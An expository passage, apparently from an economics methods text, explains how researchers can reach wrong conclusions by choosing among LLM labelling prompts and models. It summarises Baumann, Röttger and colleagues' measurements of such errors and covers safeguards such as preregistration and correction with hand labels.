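A researcher can also get a wrong result by trying several prompts and reporting the one that gives the expected answer. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how easy this is. They used 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

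Even without deliberate selection, the conclusions were wrong about 31 percent of the time for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest. Some errors are minor, because a result that just reaches statistical significance with human labels and just misses it with a model's labels counts as wrong. Errors were most common near that threshold but also occurred further from it, and high accuracy didn't reliably prevent them.

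Deliberately selecting the model and prompt was much worse. Where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses. Where human labels showed a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3 percent of cases. The number of attempts explains part of this, since 90 independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive 99 percent of the time. But even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false positive for 69.7 percent of the hypotheses.

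Even an honest economist may keep rewriting a prompt until the scores "make sense", and scores that predict investment will seem to make more sense than those that don't.

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts and settings before the analysis and reporting the results from every combination tried. A simple safeguard for a study of AI expectations is to choose the prompt that best agrees with hand labels, then freeze it before anyone links the scores to investment data.

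Correcting each estimate with hand labels also helps. Ludwig and colleagues point out that every prompt then yields an estimate of the same quantity, the answer that careful readers' labels would give. A researcher could still try many prompts and report the most favorable corrected estimate, but could no longer easily get the result they want by choosing a badly biased prompt.

Correcting for scoring errors reduces false positives but can also miss more real differences. When Baumann and colleagues mixed hand labels with uncorrected model labels, they got false positives for 30 to 38 percent of the hypotheses without a real difference. Design-based supervised learning reduced this rate considerably. Confidence-driven inference, a related method that has people label more of the texts a model probably got wrong, reduced it to about 5 percent with only 100 hand labels. But the corrected estimates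 missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 hand labels and no model labels led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20 percent.

This seems to contradict the test on Congressional bills, where adding a model's labels always helped. One likely reason is the size of the datasets. Baumann and colleagues allowed the hand-coded sample to be as much as 70 percent of the texts, which leaves little for a model to add. In the test on bills, the model's advantage also largely disappeared once people had labelled a quarter of the sample. For the nearly 150,000 calls that Jha and colleagues scored, 1,000 hand-coded calls would be less than 1 percent, so a good scorer could add a lot of precision. A researcher can check by calculating the standard error with and without the model's labels.
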